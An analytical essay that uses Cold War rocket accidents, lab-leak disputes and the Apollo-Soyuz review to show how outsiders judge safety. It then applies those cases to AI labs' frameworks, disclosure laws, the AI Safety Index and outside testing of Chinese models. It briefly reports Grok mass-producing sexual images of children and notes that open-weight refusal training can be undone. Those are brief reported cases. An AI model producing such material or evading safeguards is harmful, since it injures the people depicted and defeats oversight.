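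Such documents may be more useful for learning what laboratories did to prevent an escape. According to U.S. Right to Know, the Senate staff also reported that the institute's researchers had adapted their safety methods and equipment when they could not obtain technology from abroad. In 2019 Yuan Zhiming, a senior scientist at the institute, wrote that most Chinese laboratories lacked specialised biosafety managers. Neither point shows that a virus escaped.

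### An escape and a careless laboratory are different findings

Meselson and colleagues proved that the anthrax came from Compound 19, but wrote that outsiders did not yet know what had caused the release. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an air vent. Their account is evidence of carelessness that a map of the victims could not have supplied, because a sudden crack in a well-maintained filter could have produced the same cloud and the same deaths.

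The opposite mistake is to treat poor safety as proof of an escape. In July 2019 American regulators halted research on dangerous germs at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because its system for decontaminating waste water was inadequate. Chinese officials later cited the halt when they suggested that COVID-19 had started at Fort Detrick, but no good evidence supports this.

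Investigators need early cases, dates, genetic sequences and the laboratory's list of stored samples to find out whether a pathogen escaped. Whether the laboratory was careless is a separate question, which requires training records, accident logs and the containment level for each kind of experiment, preferably from several laboratories for comparison. National scores such as the Global Health Security Index do not provide this information because they rate whole countries. The decision to handle unfamiliar bat coronaviruses at biosafety level 2 would be open to the same criticism even if there were conclusive proof that the pandemic began with a raccoon dog.

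## Rockets and spacecraft: failures seen from afar and safety judged by partners

A large rocket that explodes on its launch pad leaves scorched ground that a satellite can photograph, so rocket accidents ought to be easier to detect than escaped germs. During the Cold War, American intelligence found some of these accidents, usually late, and missed others. Outsiders had a harder time judging how well a foreign space agency protected its crews. NASA had to make that judgment in 1975, before it let three astronauts dock with a Soviet spacecraft.

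### The explosion that killed Marshal Nedelin

On 24 October 1960 a prototype of the R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, exploded on its pad at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan while dozens of people were working around it. Estimates of the death toll run from 60 to 150. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, who had sent technicians out to repair the fuelled missile.

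Soviet officials announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. A few weeks after the rocket explosion, an American CORONA spy satellite photographed Baikonur, including disturbed ground near the pad. In December an Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion and named Nedelin as one of three victims, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*. The CIA had connected the explosion to the R-16 by October 1965, but it is unclear how much earlier it did so.

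Researchers without access to secret material took far longer. In *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, the American space writer James Oberg (1990) described more than 25 years of trying to work out what had happened. He had conflicting accounts: Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had written of a "nuclear-powered" missile, while Zhores Medvedev, who was right about Kyshtym, reported a moon rocket. Oberg knew that two Mars probes had failed at launch two weeks before the explosion, that Soviet engineers usually prepared three vehicles for a major mission, and that the planets would soon be out of position. He also believed that only one type of large Soviet rocket was flying at the time. In 1981 he wrongly proposed that a third Mars rocket had blown up.

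Several facts did not fit:

- The ships that tracked the Mars launches had set off for home before the explosion.
- Some reports involved Mikhail Yangel, a designer who had not worked on the Mars rockets.
- Another rocket took off from the supposedly wrecked pad only five weeks later.
- Penkovsky mentioned funerals at a Ukrainian rocket plant that turned out to do only military work.

By 1988 Oberg doubted his theory and regretted not printing the alternative, that the rocket was a missile. The Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* confirmed in 1989 that it was a missile. His mistake came from a wrong belief about which rockets existed, and he recovered from it by keeping track of what his theory could not explain. The ships and the reused pad, like the ecology papers on Kyshtym, were good evidence because nobody had arranged them to persuade foreigners.

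Oberg was just as careful with the death toll. When he visited the memorial at Baikonur in 1990, he counted 54 names, but Marshal Nedelin's was not among them. His guide explained that Nedelin's body had been sent home for burial and guessed that about 40 others had been too, which would bring the toll to nearly 100.

According to Oberg, a technician had probably plugged a cable into the wrong stage of the missile. A photograph of the scorched pad could not have shown this mistake, or that a commander had ignored the safety rules.

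### Two lost moon rockets

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart of the Saturn V, the rocket that took Americans to the moon. It exploded some distance from the launch site on its first flight, on 21 February 1969. A smaller Proton rocket carrying a lunar rover had also failed two days earlier.

The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* draws on declassified cables from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA had followed Soviet tracking ships and expected a lunar mission around 21 or 22 February. When some of the ships moved away, it reported "Major Soviet Space Event Cancelled". Its analysts thought the Soviets had planned one launch, when they had planned two, but allowed that a rocket might have failed very early in flight. An American radar and listening station in Turkey regularly tracked launches from Baikonur, but the N1 never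 climbed high enough for the station to detect it.

In June the American agencies issued a joint estimate of the Soviet space programme. It found "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties", as quoted in The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*. The finding accurately described the evidence the analysts had, but it offered little reassurance because they had recently missed two failures in three days.

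They did notice the next failure, on 3 July, when a second N1 exploded at the pad and seismic sensors around the Soviet Union picked up the blast. A CORONA satellite photographed the site on 3 August, and the film reached the interpreter Jack Rooney in mid-August. He saw that one of the pad's two lightning towers was down and the gratings over the flame trenches were gone. A second pad looked intact, so the Soviet Union could still launch more rockets. Less than a day after the explosion, cosmonauts who had watched it attended a party at the American embassy, and none of them mentioned it.

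Sayre Stevens, a former CIA analyst, recalled that interpreters then searched further from the pad and found older wreckage, but could not date it. But according to the article on the NSA cables, the February debris was too scattered for satellites to spot.

The photographs showed roughly when the second N1 had exploded but not why. In the June estimate, analysts came closest to the right question when they admitted that they did not know whether Soviet engineers had done static tests, in which a rocket stage fires while clamped to the ground. The Soviet Union never built a test stand for the N1's complete first stage, so its 30 engines first fired together in flight. Such a stand would have been enormous, so its absence is one of the few facts about safety practice that satellite photographs might have revealed, if analysts could have been sure they had looked everywhere.

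### What NASA asked about Soyuz

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz. A year earlier, the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 had died when their cabin suddenly lost pressure before re-entry. They were not wearing pressure suits, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. Soviet engineers then modified Soyuz to carry two people in suits.

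*The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the project, describes a great deal of access by Soviet standards. Engineers from both countries met in five joint working groups, and the Soviet side supplied written safety assessments. The two sides tested the docking equipment together in Moscow in November 1974. In December two cosmonauts rehearsed the Soviet half of the mission on Soyuz 16 while American stations tracked them. Before the joint flight, astronauts and senior NASA managers also saw the spacecraft itself at Baikonur.

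In its *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's independent safety reviewer, acknowledged that it still had no first-hand data on how Soviet managers worked. It relied on what NASA's engineers had inferred from working with the Soviet teams, and paid particular attention to the flight plan. Apollo would take off only after a fully working Soyuz had reached orbit. Soyuz would be passive for most of the joint operations, and Apollo had enough thrust to control both craft once they had docked. The panel concluded that the crew would be about as safe as on earlier American flights in Earth orbit. Much of its confidence therefore came from a flight plan that made the astronauts less dependent on Soviet safety.

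Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, warned the panel against mistaking unfamiliar practice for bad practice. In his example, recorded in *The Partnership*, a warning light came on during a check of the Apollo craft, and engineers disconnected it after finding nothing wrong. A Soviet safety board might have found this alarming, and Apollo's pure-oxygen cabin even more so.

Lunney also offered to put the panel's questions to Konstantin Bushuyev, his Soviet counterpart, so that the meeting would not feel like an inquisition. The offer was tactful, but it meant that the independent reviewers questioned the Soviet side through a man responsible for making the flight happen. Lunney's interpreter had to reassure Bushuyev that the panel had nothing to do with intelligence, because Russian has one word for both safety and security.

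### What the CIA told Senator Proxmire

William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw NASA's budget, thought the Apollo-Soyuz flight was too dangerous. After a Soyuz launch failed on 5 April 1975 and the two cosmonauts made an emergency landing, he asked the CIA for a safety assessment. By his count, five of 18 crewed Soyuz flights since 1967 had gone wrong, and two of those had killed a total of four people. An official reassurance now in the Ford Library cites 17 successful launches before the April failure. The two counts are compatible because a spacecraft can launch successfully and then fail to dock or lose its crew.

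Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, briefed the subcommittee in secret on 4 June. Two cosmonauts were then living on the Salyut 4 space station, and he did not think Soviet controllers were "in good shape to handle two missions at once". The CIA's minutes of the meeting, *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), contain no advice to cancel the flight. Duckett cautioned that most of his material came from very sensitive sources and that a version that left this material out would be misleading. Proxmire, who had opposed the flight from the start, later had part of the testimony declassified and gave it to the press, which is how the public learned of the CIA's views.

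NASA and Proxmire disagreed less about the facts than about what they meant for the astronauts:

| Evidence | Proxmire, partly citing the CIA | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 15 came home in 1974 without docking | One of the five flawed flights | It was testing automatic equipment that the joint flight would not use |
| The launch failure of April 1975 | Each time Soviet engineers solved one severe problem, another appeared | The joint flight would use a newer version of the rocket |
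| Soyuz docking systems had failed almost half the time | Soviet technology was inferior | Engineers from both countries had tested the new docking system together |
| Two Soviet missions would be in space at once | Too much for Soviet controllers | Each had its own control centre, and they would share a ground station only twice, for 1.5 minutes at most |

Proxmire's list mostly compared Soviet technology with American technology, whereas NASA asked whether a particular fault could hurt its crew. A failed docking would have been embarrassing, but Apollo could have flown home.

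The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from Soviet controllers' tendency to end a flight when something went wrong. The safety panel took it as a sign that the controllers cared about their crews, while Proxmire counted such flights as failures. A more reckless agency that continued them might have scored better on his list.

NASA did depend on its partners' honesty, which was imperfect. Soviet officials told it that Soyuz 15 had only been a test and that its night landing was planned, when the crew had actually been meant to board a space station. After the April failure, Bushuyev explained that a faulty relay had fired some explosive latches too early, so a spent rocket stage did not come away. According to *The Partnership*, he put the force on the crew at nearly 14 times gravity, while Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 18A* (2019) gives a peak of 21.3. His figure made the accident seem milder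 than it was, but his mechanical explanation, which NASA needed more, was sound.

Bushuyev added that the newer version of the rocket had already flown ten times. Those flights were weak evidence, because a rocket that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. The better argument was that engineers had changed the circuit so that the latches could no longer fire early.

### What one good flight was worth

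The two craft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for about two days. Both crews returned alive, as did the cosmonauts on Salyut 4. The most dangerous moment for the Americans came in their own spacecraft, although the public argument had been almost entirely about Soyuz. During the descent they left a landing system switched off, the thrusters kept firing, and toxic fumes entered the cabin. One astronaut briefly lost consciousness, and all three went to hospital.

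Suppose an unsafe spacecraft kills its crew on one flight in ten, which is close to Soyuz's record up to then, and a safe one on one flight in a hundred. A flight without deaths then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91. An observer who initially thought Soyuz had a 50% chance of being unsafe would lower that to 48% after a flight without deaths, or raise it to 91% after a fatal one. The Americans' survival was even weaker evidence than the Soviet crew's, because NASA had planned the mission so that its astronauts could survive many kinds of Soyuz failure.

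The later record is much more informative. No Soyuz crew died in the fifty years after Soyuz 11, over more than 120 flights. If one flight in ten were fatal, the chance of such a record would be about three in a million. The record doesn't fully vindicate NASA's judgement in 1975, because engineers kept improving the spacecraft. But NASA later commissioned a report on how it had assured itself that astronauts would be safe on Soyuz, as a possible model for judging commercial spacecraft.

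### Intelsat 708 and the price of helping

On 15 February 1996 China launched its first Long March 3B rocket from Xichang, in the south-west of the country. It carried Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower and crashed near a village.

Intelsat had reportedly paid $56 million for the launch, about half the price of a European one, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Disaster at Xichang*. The foreigners at the site knew the launch was risky. Another Long March had exploded in January 1995, and contractors who saw it had told alarming stories. The same article describes how Loral ordered everyone out of the hotel, three miles from the pad, before the 1996 launch. The evacuation is better evidence of what the companies believed about the rocket than anything they told customers, though they still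 thought the launch was worth the money.

Chinese officials reported six deaths. Wikipedia's *Intelsat 708* notes that many people suspect a far higher toll, and some Western estimates reached 500. Foreign witnesses saw flattened buildings, and the village later disappeared. Chen Lan, who writes about the Chinese space programme, has argued against a toll in the hundreds because the village had fewer than 1,000 people and the authorities usually evacuated it before launches. As at Chernobyl, distrust of the official number is not evidence for any particular higher one. The toll depends on how many people were in the village that night, and no independent investigator has established that number.

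The cause was easier to settle, because companies with money at stake could demand answers. Another satellite, Apstar 1A, was due to fly on a related Long March rocket within weeks. Its American builder, Hughes, and its insurers wanted assurance that the same fault would not affect it. The insurers required an independent review, as the U.S. House Select Committee's *The Role of Commercial Space Insurance in Technology Transfer to the PRC* explains. A Loral executive led the review, with engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz and retired experts from other Western firms. Chinese engineers showed the reviewers details of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses its movements for the guidance system. The Chinese investigation had already blamed this unit, but in May 1996 the reviewers identified a different fault within it.

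The reviewers had to check the Chinese diagnosis to judge whether the rocket was safe, and telling the Chinese engineers where it was wrong helped them fix the rocket. A team from several US agencies concluded that the review might have led China to the true cause sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), the team worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures and could apply the same methods to its missiles. Proxmire had raised a similar objection in 1975, saying that the Soviet Union's main gain from the joint flight was a view of American management.

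American investigators found that sharing the review's findings had been illegal, and Loral paid $20 million in 2002 to settle the case. The Long March rockets became much more reliable. Their next complete failure came in 2011, although two satellites reached the wrong orbits in between. The review may have helped, but Chinese managers also tightened quality control after the crash.

The United States also reclassified satellites as munitions, which blocked their export to China. American satellite makers stopped launching on Chinese rockets, so they and their insurers lost the commercial leverage that had given their engineers access to the Chinese rocket program. Governments that send assessors into foreign AI labs will have to decide in advance how much those assessors may help fix the problems they find.

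## What AI developers publish, and the scorecards built on it

Observers who cannot inspect a foreign AI lab can still read what it publishes. Several organisations use these documents to compare or grade labs. The best-known grades are in the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Such grades depend on how much a company reveals as well as how careful it is, and disclosure laws differ greatly between the European Union, the American states and China.

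### Frameworks, system cards and incident policies

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. Eight frameworks give conditions for halting development. The companies include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but none is from mainland China.

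A system card reports on an existing model, unlike a framework, which covers future ones. For the card on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested how much the model could help with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. Anthropic was not confident that the model fell below the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them.

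The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises this card alongside what eight competitors published. Z.ai, a Beijing company, reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as a measure of ability rather than risk. The index found no tests for biological or cyber risk in what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published about their flagship models.

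The most useful passages in a system card are those that the company had a reason to leave out, or that outsiders can check. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons until it added safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using a model widely inside the company before outside testers finished their work. Test scores for a released model are also fairly good evidence, because a foreign institute can run the same test, though it can't check a company's claim to monitor its internal agents that way.

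Developers publish safety research too, but a lab can write good papers on monitoring AI agents without monitoring its own. Developers' incident policies are often vague. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. It regularly reports on the criminals and state-backed groups it has caught misusing its models, but those reports mostly concern its customers' conduct rather than its own.

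### What European and American law makes public

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

Three American states have passed laws that overlap heavily. California's SB 53 applies to large developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definition, and Illinois also requires independent audits. The table lists the main duties, including those in China.

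| Jurisdiction | What the public can see | What goes to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | Little beyond summaries | A report on each model's risks; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators for each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
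| New York | Similar documents | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| China | Labels on AI-generated content | Algorithm filings, security assessments before launch, and reports of unlawful content |

These laws make the existence of a framework even weaker evidence of care, because large developers in California must publish one whether they are careful or not. Writing one is also easier now that METR (2025) has drafted a model framework, which marks the passages that come from the EU code and those that come from SB 53. A company could adapt much of it without testing anything.

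But the specific promises in a framework may now be worth more. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that promises a particular test and then skips it has broken the law. Among CSET's four kinds of costly signal, this is a stronger form of tying hands. An observer in Beijing who reads an American framework should therefore give the developer little credit for publishing it and more for any commitment precise enough that the company could clearly violate it.

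### Chinese duties that leave no public trace

Chinese companies must file their algorithms and assess the security of a generative AI service before launch. If the service produces unlawful content, they must remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report to the authorities. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. National technical standards are formally voluntary, but most companies follow them because regulators refer to them when judging compliance. A Chinese lab can thus do a great deal of testing, or get into serious trouble with its regulator, without foreign observers finding out.

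But Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and on keeping generated content within state rules, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control, and Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute knew of no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed the severe risks of the most advanced models. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law had added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Regulatory approval is therefore decent evidence that a Chinese model avoids forbidden political topics, but weak evidence that anyone has checked whether it can help build a weapon.

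Official guidance goes further than the law. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, the committee warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could still use it to assess companies, as 陈 (2026) reported in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* Companies may well change their conduct to follow it, but they don't have to publish evidence that they have.

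Chinese evaluators also test models and withhold most of the names. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Foreign readers can therefore see that Chinese evaluators are testing for these risks, but they usually can't tell which company's models have them.

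### What Chinese developers had published by December 2026

The first Chinese framework aimed at severe risks came from a state-backed laboratory rather than a company. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published it with test results in 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). The laboratory issued an updated risk assessment in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs a national standards group and called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers understand the risks, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba do.

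Companies relied on joint pledges for longer. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered them strikingly similar to Western developers' pledges, but a reviewer for the Index later dismissed them as generic.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published its own policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It also sets out who must approve a release and, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), restricts when DeepSeek may release a model's weights to the public. This restriction matters because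 DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and cannot recall the weights afterwards.

Z.ai and Alibaba had no published framework in June 2026. *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in the 2025 AI Agent Index, found none from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Z.ai did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay is a bigger sacrifice than a statement, but two weeks is short, and the announcement also advertised the model's hacking ability.

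Test results are scarcer than policies. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports the main figures:

- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.
- 31 had a published safety result for that specific model.
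- Nine of those 31 had the result at or before launch.

The 3.6% in the headline is easy to misread because SemiAnalysis counted releases back to 2021, many of them presumably too weak to do much harm. A company that tests one flagship and then releases ten small variants of it would score only 9%. The firm acknowledged that companies could have tested in private. Without the same count for American companies, the figure also can't be used to compare countries. The nine results that arrived on time are more informative, since anyone deciding whether to use a model needs them at launch.

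### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its researchers collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from public documents, press reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

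Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). Each expert graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator within them. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It kept individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

| Company | Home country | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
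|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

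OpenAI's grade is a C in the Index's table but a C+ in the text. The failing companies come from three continents, so the ranking does not simply put Western labs above Chinese ones.

Small differences between scores mean very little. If four experts graded a domain and one had raised Alibaba's grade from D- to D, that grade would have risen by 0.3, the domain score by 0.075 and the overall score by about 0.013, which could have put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is more than fifty times as large.

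### Careful companies or talkative ones?

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. They average 1.83, and the four that did not answer average 0.58. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. The split is perfect only because Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba, but the difference between the averages doesn't depend on that margin.

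Answering may have raised a company's score, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. A third factor, such as a large policy staff or corporate customers who expect documents, might also explain both the answering and the higher score.

Part of the effect arises because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, but this can't account for much of the gap. The information-sharing domain has ten indicators, including this one, so if an expert weighted them equally, moving from F to A on it would add 0.4 to the domain score and less than 0.07 to the overall score.

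The information-sharing domain as a whole is a more obvious possible explanation, since it rewards openness directly. We can check by converting the published letter grades to numbers and averaging them for each group, though the results are approximate because letter grades are coarser than the original scores.

| Domain | Five that answered | Four that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.64 | 0.18 |
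| Current harms | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Leaving out the information-sharing domain narrows the gap between the groups only from 1.27 to 1.26. The Index could still have a disclosure bias, because most of the other domains also depend on what companies reveal. An expert can give credit for a biological test or a whistleblowing policy only if someone has disclosed it.

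The domain for current harms depends least on disclosure, because it includes benchmarks that outsiders ran and incidents that journalists reported. The gap there between the companies that answered and the others is still 1.22, which is the best evidence in the Index that the two groups differ in more than openness. It is not conclusive, since the experts knew which company they were grading and a good impression in one domain can carry over to another. The domain also mostly measures how released models behave, which is only part of a safety posture. In this domain, Meta, which answered, got the same D- as DeepSeek, while Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-.

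xAI offers something like a before-and-after comparison. It led the second tier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), then failed to return the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. But its conduct had also given the experts more to object to. They cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the missing survey.

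The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them. Companies so rarely disclose some important precautions, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, that the Index leaves them out.

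### What silence should cost a company

Giving no credit for an undisclosed precaution is a simple rule, but it treats silence as proof that the precaution does not exist. How wrong that is depends on local habits. Suppose that half of all labs test their models for help with biological weapons, and that labs which don't test never claim to. In one country, 80% of the labs that test say so publicly. In another, where results go to a ministry, only 20% do. (These figures are invented.)

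If 50 of 100 labs in the first country do not test and 10 test without saying so, a silent lab there has a 10 in 60, or 17%, chance of testing. If 50 of 100 labs in the second do not test and 40 test without saying so, the chance is 40 in 90, or 44%. Across ten such precautions, a wholly silent lab would have 1.7 of them on average in the first country and 4.4 in the second. A grader who gives both labs zero therefore underrates both, but the second much more.

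Mistral looks more like a lab in the first country because it is based in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice and sells to customers who are used to reading Western system cards. Its silence therefore probably reflects a lack of precautions. DeepSeek looks more like a lab in the second country, so its score of 0.47 is a less reliable guide to its conduct than Mistral's 0.33, though both are failing grades. However, the invented figures assume that labs in both countries are equally likely to test. If Chinese regulators never ask about biological weapons and Chinese labs do only what regulators ask, the true share in the second country could be far below half.

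The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, on the panel. Even so, the published comments on the three Chinese companies say that their ratings mostly reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and describe leaving the matter to government guidance as "complete passivity". That is a reasonable criticism of a company's initiative, but an outsider estimating the risk of an accident should count a precaution whether the company thought of it or a ministry ordered it.

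In June, the experts gave DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks because it had none. Its new policy will presumably earn it a better grade in the next edition, but the grade would rise by the same amount whether or not its safety posture had improved. If DeepSeek had no such procedures until December, the F was deserved and its posture has improved. But DeepSeek may have only written down what it was already doing, in which case the F penalized it for not disclosing its procedures.

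### A publisher with a cause

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and another in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. One of the Index's indicators is whether companies endorsed the second letter. The only signatories from the nine companies were Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and a few ordinary employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

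A company could take every sensible precaution and still oppose a ban, so the indicator measures public attitude rather than safety posture. It affects the scores as little as answering the survey does, and a Chinese company did better on it than the American ones. The institute influences the scores more through its choice of domains and experts. It made existential safety one-sixth of the total, and no company scored above a D+ in that domain. Another indicator is whether a company reports to a G7 scheme, though the institute noted that the scheme does not cover China, where three of the companies are based.

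There is still a good case for indices like this one. The institute asked every company the same questions and printed the evidence it gave the experts, with links, in about a hundred pages of appendices. Readers who distrust the grades can use the appendices instead, which show, for instance, that Meta tested its model for biological risk and Mistral reported no such test. The institute also kept 35 of the previous edition's indicators, which makes changes over time easier to follow. Low marks for silence give companies a reason to publish more, which would make later editions more accurate. Companies may respond with polished documents that take little effort to write, but even these give outsiders something to check.

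### Other scorecards, and why they agree

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks against standard principles of risk management, checking, for example, whether they identify risks systematically and set measurable limits. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own experts did the grading. If the two rank a company similarly, an observer should therefore count that as little more than one opinion.

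METR gives no grades. It checks whether each framework contains nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Five companies appear in both METR's comparison and the Index's domain for safety frameworks:

| Company | Elements METR found, out of nine | Grade from the Index's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ |
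| Google DeepMind | 9 | C |
| Meta | 9 | C- |
| xAI | 6 | D |

The two agree that xAI's framework is the weakest of the five. METR's method can't distinguish between the other four, and it would also give full marks to G42 and Microsoft. A checklist is easier to apply consistently than a grade, but it doesn't measure quality. For example, METR found that xAI's policy covered accountability, while the Index's experts complained that it named no clear decision-maker and no body for audit or oversight. The comparison is also slightly out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks between the two assessments. The experts say these revisions weakened some of the companies' earlier promises to pause.

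Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how open AI developers are, not how careful they are. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its sources of training data. The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten developers, who averaged 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and the 14 covered averaged 58. The two groups were not identical, but much of the increase came from information that developers made public during the review. A company's score can therefore rise by half in seven months without any change in how it tests its models.

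## Tests that outsiders run on released AI models

A company's documents show only what it has decided to reveal, but anyone who can use its released model can test how the model behaves. For most Chinese models, any published safety test results have to come from outsiders, because the developers rarely publish their own.

Open-weight models are the easiest to test because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how they respond. A tester who runs one on their own computers doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't watch the test or change the model partway through. Others can later repeat the test on exactly the same model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so testers see only its answers, after any filtering by the developer. The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, so American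 testers can examine Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese testers can examine American ones.

Releasing a model openly also rules out some precautions that a tester might look for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model loses these options for every copy that people download, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

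### The American study of DeepSeek

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, published its study of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). CAISI ran copies of the DeepSeek models' weights rather than using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

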